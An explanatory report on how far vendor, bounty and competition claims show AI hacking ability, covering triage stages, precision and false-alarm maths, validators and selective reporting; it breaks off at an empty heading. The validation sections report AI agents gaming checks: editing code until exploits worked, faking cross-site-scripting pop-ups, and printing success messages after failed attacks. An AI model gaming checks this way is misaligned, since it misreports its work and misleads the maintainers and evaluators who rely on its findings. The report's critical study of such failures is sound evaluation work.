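# Reliability of vendor and competition claims as evidence of AI hacking capability

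## What is claimed, and the path from a model's output to a fixed flaw

AI systems built on large language models can search software for security flaws, write attacks that use those flaws and sometimes carry out the attacks. Most public evidence of this ability comes from parties with a stake in the results: companies that train the models, security firms that sell products built on them, and organisers of hacking competitions. Governments and AI safety researchers use their figures to judge how dangerous a model would be if misused. The figures count different things, and two figures for the same programme can differ by a factor of sixty. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026), the maker of the Claude models, listed 37,966 possible flaws that its models had reported in open-source software and 629 that the software's developers had fixed.

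### One bug and its vocabulary

Thumbline, an invented example, is an open-source library (code that anyone may read and reuse) that shrinks photographs into thumbnails. A photo-sharing site runs it on every picture its users upload. Each picture file includes a count of the colours it uses. Thumbline reserves memory for 256 colours, then copies in as many as the count specifies. If the count is 300, the library writes past the end of the reserved memory and overwrites whatever the program keeps there.

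A bug is any mistake in a program. If Thumbline tinted every thumbnail slightly green, that would be only a bug. The colour-table mistake is also a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone break one of the software's security guarantees, in this case that a stranger's picture cannot take over the server. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) draw a similar line and exclude behaviour without a security impact. Whether a bug counts as a vulnerability depends on the project's threat model, the statement of which attackers the software is meant to keep out. If Thumbline's documentation told users to open only their own files, a maintainer (someone who looks after the project and decides what to fix) could fairly call the same overflow a plain bug.

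An exploit is a working input or program that uses a vulnerability to do harm. Here it would be a picture whose 44 surplus colours overwrite the right bytes to make the server run an attacker's commands. Security researchers usually write a proof of concept instead, which demonstrates the flaw without doing damage. The flaw is a zero-day until Thumbline's makers learn about it. They then write a patch (a one-line check would do) and settle on a severity, a rating of how much harm the vulnerability could do, usually low, medium, high or critical. A crash might be rated medium and a takeover of the server critical, so the rating depends on whether anyone can turn the crash into a takeover.

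The custom is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainer privately and both keep it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. They publish when a patch is ready. Some organisations also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for valid reports. After publication, the flaw normally gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number.

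Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a post to an open-source security mailing list, argued that maintainers should treat any flaw found with a public model as already public and fix it in the open rather than under embargo. Several groups using such models had reported the same flaw while it was still under embargo, and an attacker with a similar model could have found it too.

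### From candidate to fix

CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), a guide by open-source maintainers and Google security staff, divides the work into scanning, triage, fixing, and installing fixes, and warns that nearly all the attention goes to scanning. Dividing the work into more stages makes the numbers easier to interpret, because different people do the counting at different stages and have different interests in the result.

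The path starts with the choice of a target. Usually only the model's operator knows the full list of software the model was tried on. A company will find more flaws if it picks neglected projects and get better publicity if it picks a famous browser. Either way, it gains little by disclosing the projects where the model found nothing.

Next, the operator runs the model. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how Anthropic tested a model that it opened to selected organisations in April 2026. They put a program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and had the model score each file from 1 to 5 for its chance of holding an interesting flaw. Thumbline's colour-table reader, which handles data from strangers, would probably score a 5. The team then set separate copies of the model to work on different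 files, with a prompt that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." Each copy reads code, runs the program to test its guesses, and either writes a report or answers that there is no bug. The operator counts the runs and totals the bill, and looks better when both figures are low.

A model's output is a candidate finding, something the model reports as a vulnerability before anyone has checked it. The count of candidate findings is the largest on the path to a fixed flaw and the easiest to raise. Longer runs raise it, and so do duplicates, as when three copies of the model each report the Thumbline overflow from a different file. The model's maker does the counting, and a high count brings it attention and customers. A high count also supports the maker's case, if it is making one, that the model is too dangerous for general release.

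A validator is an automatic check that narrows down the candidates by accepting a finding only if a test succeeds. For Thumbline, the test could be to feed the 300-colour picture to a copy of the library running under AddressSanitizer, a tool that halts a program when it touches memory it should not. A halt proves that the memory error exists, but not that an attacker can reach the faulty code in real use. The CNCF guide criticises proofs of concept that attack a model's own imitation of the application rather than the application itself. The vendor normally chooses the validator, and so decides whether to favour a longer list of findings or one with fewer false positives.

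Human reviewers then begin triage, deciding whether each report is real, new and serious. A candidate is called a true positive if it proves real and a false positive if it doesn't, but these labels mean little unless the reader knows who assigned them. Anthropic hired six outside security firms for this review. It counts a finding as a true positive when the firm confirms the bug, even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it. Anthropic therefore pays the firms that determine its success rate, although they have their own reputations to protect.

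At this stage, precision is the share of findings that are true positives, and recall is the share of existing vulnerabilities that the model found. Suppose a model reports ten candidates in Thumbline, reviewers confirm four separate vulnerabilities, and the library contains eight. Precision is then 40% and recall is 50%. Nobody knows the total number of vulnerabilities in real software, so vendors can publish precision but can seldom publish recall.

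The next step is to send the report, and senders have different incentives. A company that sends reports in bulk can advertise the total. A bounty hunter works for money and rank, so the scoring rules affect which reports are worth sending. According to *Report States*, a page from the bounty platform HackerOne, a hunter gains 7 reputation points for a resolved report and loses 5 for one that shows no valid, reproducible issue, or 10 for spam. A report marked "informative" doesn't change the score. A duplicate, meaning a report of a flaw that someone else has already reported or fixed, can still earn 2 points if it arrives before the original becomes public. If all of a hunter's reports end as either resolved or invalid, and *p* is the valid share, the score rises when 7*p* is greater than 5(1 − *p*). This is true when *p* is above 5/12, or about 42%, so a human or an AI system can climb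 the rankings with more than half of its reports wrong.

The maintainer is often the first person to judge a reported flaw who isn't paid by the finder. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the process at curl, a widely used tool for moving data over networks. A team of seven assesses each report, which takes from hours to several days. They dismiss most reports, move some to the public list of ordinary bugs and accept a small fraction as vulnerabilities. Of about eighty vulnerabilities they confirmed over some five years, they rated two above medium severity. Maintainers have reasons to prefer a low count, since each accepted report requires a patch and an advisory and reflects badly on the project, and many of them do this work in their spare time. But they also know the code best, and wrongly dismissing a report leaves their own users exposed. Owners on HackerOne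 often close a report as "informative" when they have decided to accept the risk it describes, so a closed report is not always false.

A patch is stronger evidence, because somebody thought the flaw worth a change to the code. Patches arrive late, so a low count in the early months is weak evidence. They are also hard to count, because curl's maintainers publish their fixes for low and medium vulnerabilities without mentioning security until the release, and other projects never issue an advisory. Anthropic reported 629 patches, while VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217, using entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's own public ledger. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and has an audience for debunking.

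A CVE number often comes from the software's own maker, which has the right of first refusal on numbering the flaw. The maker may want a short list of flaws, while a researcher building a reputation would want a long one. The CVE Program's rules limit how much either can influence the count. Flaws that developers can fix independently should get separate numbers, but forty applications that share Thumbline's faulty code must share one. If the assigning body can't reach a clear decision after an honest effort, it should assign a number anyway, so a CVE is weaker proof than it seems.

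These later steps leave traces that outsiders can study. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) used them to examine Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave large firms early access to Mythos Preview. It found that firms with access disclosed more vulnerabilities, with no detectable fall in measured quality and no slowdown in fixing.

Use by attackers comes last, and security firms measure it by counting the attacks they detect. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports the 1% figure, along with a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping research more than attacks. Firms that sell lists of exploited flaws benefit when most other flaws seem safe to ignore. The share could also be low because flaws were patched before attackers used them, or because some attacks went undetected, so it is poor evidence about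 what the models can do.

### Where the claims come from

Product and model launches produce the most quoted numbers. The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026) covers a typical launch, which paired a perfect benchmark score with two zero-days from OpenAI's tests. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that its cyber model had found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Fadilpašić (2026) noted in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that people were already discussing a third of these issues in public. Those issues may still have needed fixing, but they do not show that the model can discover unknown flaws.

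Bug bounty leaderboards are a second source of claims. The security company XBOW built much of its reputation on its AI system's rank at HackerOne. Competitions are a third source. Their organisers can plant flaws and measure what share of them a system finds, as the US defence research agency DARPA did in its AI Cyber Challenge. But organisers also want a contest that looks hard and a result that people will talk about. The choice of contest can determine how well a system does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an AI system that placed in the top 3% of a 2025 contest for high-school students and solved nothing in a professional one. Even within a single event, the winner can depend on the measure. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in benchmarks run by the training company Hack The Box, AI-assisted teams were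 faster, but the best human team solved more challenges.

The remaining source is company reports on attackers. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described misuse of Google's Gemini and of other companies' tools. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, highlighted the report's boldest claim, which was that a system called exploit_agent had run an attack and left noisy traces. That February, the *International AI Safety Report* had listed no known end-to-end attack by a general-purpose AI system in the real world. Outsiders rarely see the logs behind company reports, and the companies that publish them often sell defences, which gives them a reason to make the threat vivid. When the attackers used the company's own model, the company also has a reason to play the threat down, because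 the misuse is embarrassing.

### Existence, rate and comparison claims

An existence claim is that a system did something once. A rate claim gives how often the system does it, or at what cost. A comparison claim is that the system does it better than something else, such as an older model or a human team. The Mythos launch included all three.

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The vulnerability lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts ordinary internet connections. The flawed code and the patch are enough to establish that the vulnerability exists. Together with the record of the run, they are also good evidence that the model found it, regardless of how many other runs failed.

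Failures matter most when estimating a rate. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand that together cost just under $20,000 and turned up several dozen other findings. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight. Anyone who quoted it as the price of such a flaw could be wrong by a factor of 400. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends reporting cost per success instead, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. That still requires an agreed definition of success, and "several dozen findings" is not yet a count of confirmed vulnerabilities. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and Lie (2026) called the whole launch a "highlight reel" and argued that nobody could tell whether the examples were typical without knowing the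 number of false alarms in the model's raw output. This is a strong objection to any rate inferred from the examples, but it doesn't weaken the evidence for the OpenBSD flaw itself.

In the comparison, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Mozilla's Firefox browser, while Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 produced two in several hundred attempts. A fair comparison needs the same targets, a similar number of attempts and one definition of success. The gap is far too wide to be luck, but it only shows a difference in skill at exploiting known vulnerabilities, since the test used ones that Opus 4.6 had already found and Mozilla had since patched. The test did not compare how well the two models find flaws, and it included no human experts. Schneier and Lie described the result as Mythos turning vulnerabilities "it found" into attacks, which claims more than the experiment supports.

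### Why risk assessors look at such claims

Controlled tests are an alternative to these claims, but ordinary test setups may show less than a heavily engineered system can do. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions outside groups that got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had measured. They did this by adding scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

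Results also depend on the budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes. AISI and the security firm Irregular found that recent models make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of between five and six points per doubling. A test with the smaller budget could therefore place a model below a danger threshold that it would cross with the larger one.

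Fixed tests can also become too easy to show how capable a model is. AISI has since reported success rates near 100% for Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite, even at 2.5 million tokens, so the upper limit of their ability is very uncertain. A model may also have seen a benchmark's answers in training, but it cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. Vendors' campaigns against real software avoid both problems, and they run at a scale few test suites match. An average AISI run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10, while Anthropic's search of OpenBSD alone took a thousand runs.

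## False positives and how findings are validated

Running a model a thousand times on one codebase increases its chances of finding real flaws and of reporting ones that don't exist. A published count of flaws therefore depends on how many false reports the model produced and how those reports were filtered out before the count.

### Why most alarms can be false

The false-alarm rate joins precision and recall as a third measure of how well a tool separates vulnerable code from sound code. Let TP be the number of vulnerable functions it flags and FN the number it misses. Let FP be the number of sound functions it flags and TN the number it leaves alone. Then:

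- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Precision is the share of the tool's reports that are correct, while the false-alarm rate is the share of sound code that the tool flags. Statisticians call the false-alarm rate, FP / (FP + TN), the "false positive rate". Security vendors often use that name for the share of reports that are false (1 − precision), which can differ from the statisticians' figure almost a hundredfold.

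Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable. A model with 90% recall flags nine of the ten. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags about 100 of the 9,990 functions that are not vulnerable. Only nine of the roughly 109 reports are real, so precision is about 8%. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who builds hacking agents at XBOW, used the same reasoning to explain why vulnerability reports from language models were so often wrong. In *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, he gave the example of a 99% accurate medical test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A person who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

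Adding a validator that keeps 80% of the real findings and rejects 98% of the false ones leaves, on average, 7.2 real findings and two false ones. Precision rises to about 78% and recall falls to 72%. The reviewer reads about nine reports instead of 109, but the validator discards roughly two real vulnerabilities that the model had found.

The odds that a function is vulnerable start at 10 to 9,990. A flag from the model multiplies those odds by 90, its recall divided by its false-alarm rate, and confirmation by the validator multiplies them by 80/2, or 40. If the program had one vulnerable function instead of ten, their combined precision would be only 26%. A precision figure measured on neglected software will therefore not apply to a well-defended browser. The calculation also assumes that the validator's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If both tend to make the same mistakes, the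 validator multiplies the odds by far less than 40.

### From the model's word to a working exploit

The model's own confidence is the weakest check on its findings. Airbnb's code-review prompt tells the model to drop any finding below 0.7 confidence and to miss a theoretical issue rather than add noise. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, ran that prompt on 40 code changes that had introduced vulnerabilities Airbnb later confirmed and fixed. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 caught 32% of them. It reported nothing at all in 74% of the cases it missed, most plausibly because of the prompt's strict filter. In one case, Sonnet noticed code that bypassed an authorisation check but described it as unconventional programming. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 concluded from the same code that anyone could trigger a privileged operation without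 logging in.

Errors also get through because a confident, fluent report can rest on a misreading. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the text editor Vim. Vim has two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the Haiku operating system, and no build includes both. A model traced a path from one to the other and reported a flaw that could never occur. Letting the model run commands doesn't prevent such errors. Dolan-Gavitt showed an agent that made a quoting mistake and offered its own machine's password file as proof that it had broken into the target.

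A second model can judge the first one's reports, but *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a case where this failed badly. During a month-long search of seven targets, more than 80 agents, including ten assigned to review the finding, endorsed a supposed flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The flaw would have let an attacker decrypt messages by watching how the library responded to altered ones. A fresh copy of the model then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The library responded identically in the cases an attacker would have needed to tell apart, so the flaw did not exist. The agents had all made the same wrong assumption, so their agreement was very weak evidence that the flaw was real.

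Judges also reject real flaws. Agarwal's agents unanimously rejected an overflow in the colour-management library lcms2 because they thought no attacker could plausibly deliver the 174 MB file needed to trigger it. Another agent, told to look for better triggers, found a 4.8 KB file that worked, and the flaw received a CVE.

Agarwal also cites a measurement in which model judges accepted 96% of correct items but rejected fewer than 25% of wrong ones. A judge of vulnerability reports with those rates would multiply the odds that an accepted report is correct by at most 0.96/0.75, or about 1.3. In the example above, that would raise precision from 8% to about 10%. Judges may accept wrong reports partly because they read the finder's argument, and *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report itself can bias the verdict. Agarwal withheld the finder's reasoning from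 some reviewers and added a model from another company at the end. That model removed about five candidates that had survived every earlier stage, around 3% of all rejections, which is a small but useful gain.

Running the code gives a different kind of evidence. *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a proof of vulnerability, which shows a broken security property in isolation, from a proof of exploitability, which shows an attacker gaining a new power over a deployed system. A crash under a memory checker, like Thumbline's under AddressSanitizer, is only a proof of vulnerability. The test program may have privileges that an attacker would lack, or the error may be a stray one-byte read that nobody can use.

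A test can also pass without showing a flaw in the original code. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), an account of the network company's scans of its own code, describes agents that edited the source code until their exploit worked, then reported the bug they had created. Cloudflare now runs every test against an untouched copy of the code. In Agarwal's search, a test meant to show that the wolfSSL library leaked a secret value had instead detected the test's own computation of that value.

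The memory checker detects only memory errors, and some of the worst flaws are of other kinds. Shakevsky and colleagues describe one in telnetd, a remote-login program, which passed a visitor's input to the login command without sanitizing it. An attacker could add an option that skipped the password check and take full control. More than 212,000 devices on the internet were exposed. The flaw caused no memory error, so a validator that requires a crash would have rejected the report.

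For flaws of that sort, testers can plant a secret. XBOW puts a long random string where no attacker should be able to read it, such as a file on the server, a row in the database or another user's private profile. If the agent returns the string, it got in. A model can't guess the string, so the check is hard to cheat. XBOW used it, along with other validators, on packaged web applications from Docker Hub, a public collection, and attacked each one 100 times for each type of flaw. By August 2025 it had reported 174 vulnerabilities, 22 of which had CVE numbers, and about 650 more were pending.

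Most false positives came from careless preparation. When the testers had not changed a default password, the agent logged in as the administrator and collected the string. The method also misses flaws that let an attacker change or break something without reading anything, and it works only on systems where the tester can plant the string.

A tester usually can't plant a secret on somebody else's live website. One alternative is a replayed timing test, which suits SQL injection, a flaw that lets a visitor's input run as a database command. XBOW's validator requires the agent to supply two web requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and another for five. Ordinary code then sends both requests again and measures the difference in response time. A slow or erratic server could produce such a gap by chance, and a filter that blocks the pause command would hide a real injection.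 Dolan-Gavitt lists database checks that need no cooperation from the target among those with somewhat more false positives. A timing test therefore works on more targets than a planted secret does, but it probably isn't more reliable.

Such checks leave more room for cheating. Dolan-Gavitt gave three examples, all involving cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker's script run in the browser of someone visiting a trusted site. The validator opened a web address supplied by the agent and looked for a pop-up message from the target site.

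- The validator did not check what type of address it had received. An agent supplied one that was itself a script, so the pop-up appeared without any flaw in the site.
- The team had switched off the browser rule that keeps different sites apart. A model used the gap to rewrite the browser's history, presumably so that its own page seemed to belong to the target.
- The validator also accepted a message in the browser's log, a concession to sites whose firewalls block pop-ups. A model found a way to satisfy that check as well.

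Making such checks stricter lets fewer false findings through but rejects more real ones. To confirm that an attacker can read any file on a server, a validator might require one web request that returns the password file. Some false findings will pass, for instance when the agent fetches a file that only looks like the password file. A stricter validator might require a program that takes any file name and returns that file's contents, but it will reject some real flaws that the agent could not exploit so fully.

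### When an exploit counts as proof

A working exploit is the strongest of these checks, but only if someone other than the model decides what counts as working. *PoC-Gym* (Gezgin, Das and colleagues, 2026) gave three models descriptions of 20 known vulnerabilities in Java software and asked for programs that exploited them. A program passed if it ran without error and printed an agreed success message, which it was supposed to print only after checking that the attack had taken effect. In some runs it also had to reach a line of code that an earlier analysis had marked as suspicious. Of 338 runs, 116 passed. Gezgin and colleagues then traced which code each program had executed and found that only 65 had reached the vulnerable function, so 44% of the apparent successes were false.

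The false passes were often crude. One program attacked its own imitation of the flawed code, another created the expected file through permitted calls, and a third printed the success message even when its own check had failed. Requiring programs to reach a suspicious line made a large difference. Without this requirement, 52 of 60 runs passed, and 30 of those passes were false. With it, 64 of 278 runs passed, and 21 of those were false. The tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may cheat less often or more skilfully.

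*MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can be led into writing vulnerable code, had a far better result than *PoC-Gym*. It re-ran 100 of the successful exploits, each against a fresh copy of the software, and confirmed all of them by hand. With no errors in 100, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. Unlike in *PoC-Gym*, the benchmark supplied the exploits, so the model under test played no part in the check.

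Shakevsky and colleagues let a model write the exploit but don't let it control the check. Their validator issues a challenge that the exploit can meet only by performing the claimed action, such as reading a file, so a canned success message fails. The validator accepted 510 exploits across 50 widely used systems. The team had time to select only 100 findings for human review and disclosure, and 12 CVEs had followed by July 2026, so outside confirmation covered only a small part of the 510.

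Requiring an exploit loses the most real vulnerabilities. *Ulysses* (2026) sampled published advisories for real software and estimates that roughly half had no proof of exploit. Someone could probably have written an exploit for many of these flaws, but a strict rule requiring one at the time of reporting would have rejected the reports. Cloudflare has such a rule and treats any finding without a working test as fake. Its agents can request missing tools or test systems, and they had filed 25,472 requests across 128 code repositories. One asked for a machine running the FreeBSD operating system to confirm an exploit end to end. Until someone supplies the machine, a finding of that kind doesn't count, even if the flaw is real.

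### Measured precision of coding agents

Published measurements have improved a great deal since 2025, though the studies differ too much to form a single trend. An early study, the security company Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), tested two coding agents on 11 large open-source Python web applications. Semgrep's researchers asked the agents to find six types of flaw and checked all 445 findings by hand. Of these, 67 (15%) were real.

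Li and colleagues tested later versions of both agents on 24 current projects. In June 2026 Semgrep published a new benchmark, *3.5x more true positives*, which also measures recall against a set of flaws that its own researchers had established.

| Study | Agent or model | Findings judged | Precision | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, 2025 | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | 330 | 14% | Semgrep's researchers |
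| Semgrep, 2025 | Codex (o4-mini) | 115 | 18% | Semgrep's researchers |
| Li and colleagues, C and C++ | Codex (GPT-5.4) | 22 | 91% | Codex, with human checks |
| Li and colleagues, C and C++ | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 54 | 26% | Codex, with human checks |
| Li and colleagues, Java | Codex (GPT-5.4) | 22 | 68% | Codex, with human checks |
| Li and colleagues, Java | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 77 | 18% | Codex, with human checks |
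| Semgrep, 2026 | Opus 4.8 | not given | 71% | Semgrep's researchers |
| Semgrep, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | not given | 69% | Semgrep's researchers |

The 2025 scores are out of date, but the study shows that an average can hide large differences between bug types, applications and runs. Claude Code was right in 22% of its reports of one kind of missing permission check and in 5% of its reports of SQL injection. For that permission check, all ten of its reports on one application were real and all seven on another were false. Even on the first application, three identical runs produced three, six and eleven findings.

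Semgrep gave Claude Code an 86% "false positive rate", meaning that 86% of its reports were false. In the strict sense, the false-alarm rate is the share of opportunities for a false alarm that produced one, and it was only about 0.7%. The applications had about 7,000 Python files, each checked for six types of flaw, which gave about 42,000 opportunities, and Claude Code raised 284 false alarms. A proper measurement would need code known to be sound. Recently patched code is one candidate, and *Mythos and Cybersecurity* mentions tests in which models that caught nearly every real bug also reported flaws in patched code.

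The prompt probably contributed to the noise. It told the agent that someone had reported several vulnerabilities of the given type and asked it to find them all, which encourages a model to report something. Semgrep's 2026 prompt lists patterns to skip and suggests how to investigate. The rise from 14% to 71% therefore reflects better instructions and different software as well as better models. Tuning alone can raise precision a lot. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, the design-software company Figma raised the precision of its review agents from 15% to 80% by hand-labelling the false positives in eight weeks of code changes.

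Codex's 91% precision in the study by Li and colleagues is somewhat suspect because Codex also judged the reports. The researchers checked 621 of its labels by hand, across all the tools in the study, and agreed with 94% of them. They checked up to ten reports per tool and repository, which should have covered most of Codex's own reports because it made so few. The small sample is a bigger weakness, since two false reports out of 22 are compatible with a true false share between about 3% and 28%. The gap between Codex and Claude Code is still too wide to be explained by chance, and Li and colleagues found a likely reason in the logs. Codex ran 32 commands or searches for every flaw it reported, compared with 21 for Claude Code, which tended to report suspicious code before it had fully traced the data.

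These figures are for leading commercial models. Anyone can use open models without paying a vendor, but *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) found many false positives and very low accuracy among those running on a local server.

A tool with high precision can also miss most vulnerabilities. In Semgrep's 2026 test, Opus 4.8 found 13% of the known vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 found 9%, because on their own the models never examined most of the places where a flaw could be. Semgrep's product, which first lists those places and then gives them to Opus one by one, found 43.5% at about the same precision. Semgrep sells that product, and in a test by its competitor Endor Labs, *AI SAST benchmark 2x more real vulnerabilities*, the Endor Labs tool came first. Endor Labs built its list of known flaws by pooling what all the tools had found and adding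 some from manual review. Flaws that everybody missed are not on the list, so recall measured against it is an upper estimate.

An incomplete list of known flaws also distorts precision, in the opposite direction. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri decline to report precision for this reason. In one of their tests, the known flaw exposed private messages through one part of a service. Sonnet 4.6 missed it but reported eight missing permission checks in neighbouring parts, all of which could be real. A benchmark that counts every unlisted finding as false would have scored these as eight errors. Li and colleagues counted unlisted findings as false in a separate test on known C and C++ flaws, and Codex's precision was 40%. It was 91% on the current projects, where somebody judged each report on its merits. The code was different, so the counting rule may not explain the whole gap.

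Some companies publish the number of findings that survive each stage. Cloudflare began with 20,799 candidate findings, of which about 12,057 survived validation. Adding findings from another system brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates and 1,154 findings that were low-risk or in the wrong place, and sent the remaining 7,245 to its engineers. Dividing 7,245 by 20,799 does not give the precision, because duplicates can be real and some findings came from the other system. Models also did most of the validation. The first round used the same model as the search, and a different model judged the findings that survived. Cloudflare reports that its validator's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11% and attributes the drop to better preparation of the search. A more lenient validator would produce the same drop, and only a human check of a random sample could show which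 explanation is right. Cloudflare claims no recall figure, but a single run of its early system found only about half of what repeated runs found.

Percentages from two studies can be compared only if both studies applied the same test at the same stage of the process. Anthropic's 94.2% true-positive rate, for example, covers the findings its reviewers had assessed, not everything the model produced.

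### Real behaviour that breaks no promise

No validator can determine whether the software was supposed to do what the exploit made it do. For example, many home storage devices have a web interface that deliberately lets users read any file on the machine. An agent that uses it to fetch a planted secret passes one of the XBOW checks that are hardest to cheat, without having found a vulnerability. Dolan-Gavitt lists intended behaviour as the "false positive" that remains even with planted secrets.

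Open-source maintainers see many reports of this kind. *Fabricated conditions in AI security reports*, a maintainer's blog post, describes exploits that call an internal function directly, bypassing its usual safeguards. Others require an attacker who has already broken in by another route, but the reports present the consequences as a new flaw. Anyone can reproduce these exploits, but they aren't valid findings because the developers never claimed that the software could withstand an attacker in that position.

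Cloudflare tries to catch such cases early by requiring the agent to identify the attacker and the boundary the attack crosses before it can file a report. This removes findings such as that a user with permission to write to a database can write to it. But in Cloudflare's system another agent works out the threats to each program, and Shakevsky and colleagues also use models to infer a project's trust boundaries from its documentation, because projects seldom define them precisely. The exploit then proves that an attacker can cross a boundary a model inferred, which the software may not be meant to enforce. Cloudflare can ask its own engineers whether it is, while an outsider scanning open-source code has to ask the maintainer.

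Maintainers do not always give a clear answer. Dolan-Gavitt reported that XBOW's agent could read any file on a server running the demonstration version of MapProxy, a mapping program. People had put the demonstration on the open internet, though arguably nobody should, and the maintainers had not replied after 90 days. OpenSSL accepted one of Agarwal's fixes as a security fix but gave it no CVE because nobody had found a way to trigger the flaw remotely.

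If Thumbline's maintainers classify its overflow as a bug rather than a vulnerability because their documentation tells users to open only their own files, a count of vulnerabilities should exclude it. A photo-sharing site that ignored the documentation is still open to attack, and a model that wrote a working exploit has still shown that it can exploit the overflow. This kind of rejection lowers the vendor's precision but is not evidence against the model's skill. A rejection because the exploit never worked counts against both.

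## Selective reporting of targets, runs and results

A list of vulnerabilities that an AI system found can be accurate in every entry and still give a false idea of how often the system succeeds. Whoever runs the system chooses which software to scan, how many runs to make, which runs to report and which successes to describe in detail, and each of these choices can make the system look more capable than it is.

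### Four choices behind a published result

Carlini and colleagues focused Mythos Preview on memory errors in heavily audited C and C++ programs. They say they did so because the flaws left in such code are hard to find, AddressSanitizer confirms them easily, and the team had long experience of exploiting them. These are good reasons, but the choice makes the results weak evidence about other kinds of flaw, such as a missing permission check on a website.

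Narrowing the target can greatly change the result. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five other models on two of the flaws from the Mythos launch, with eight runs per model. When Opus 4.6 received the whole OpenBSD source file, it blamed the wrong function in all eight runs. When it received only the faulty function, which spared it much of the search, it worked out at least two of the flaw's three components every time.

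Test sets can favour the system in a less obvious way. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) tested ten small, cheap models on 95 CVEs credited to the AI system of their own company, AISLE. The best model rediscovered 65 of them (68%) in four passes. The set contained only flaws that an AI system had already found, and the models were given the names of the vulnerable files. Simecek and colleagues acknowledge that the 68% therefore measures rediscovery. A search of a whole project would probably find a smaller share.

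The number of runs matters because a language model can answer the same request differently each time. In the AISLE test, 62% of the successes appeared in only some of four identical passes, and a single pass found on average 68% of what the four found combined. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes ten identical scans of Pillow, an image library. Three scans found on average 76% of what the ten found combined.

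When a vendor pools many runs and counts unchecked reports, most of what it adds to its total will be reports that appear in only some runs. In five identical scans for *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85% of the reference flaws that a model found appeared in every scan, but only 14% of its other reports did.

Anyone who runs a test several times can publish only the best result. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports the results of running an entire study twice. One model's yield could change by a third between the two runs. After a change to its setup, GPT-5.5 produced 17 fewer confirmed findings in the first run but five more in the second, so a vendor could have reported that the change hurt performance or that it helped.

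Google Project Zero (2024) described one "successful run" in which its Big Sleep agent found a vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database engine. The team gave the agent "a number of" recent code changes as starting points, and did not publish how many there were or how many runs failed. But it claimed little beyond the flaw itself, and thought a fuzzer (a program that feeds software random inputs) tailored to the target would probably do at least as well. For a later batch of 20 flaws, iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* cites a Google vice president's description of "a large scale run".

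Anthropic described the OpenBSD flaw at length because it was the most critical result of a thousand runs, so readers know little about the several dozen other findings. The flaw was memorable because it was 27 years old, but Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) object in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that a flaw's age does not show how exploitable it is or how hard it was to find.

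### What ten successes can mean

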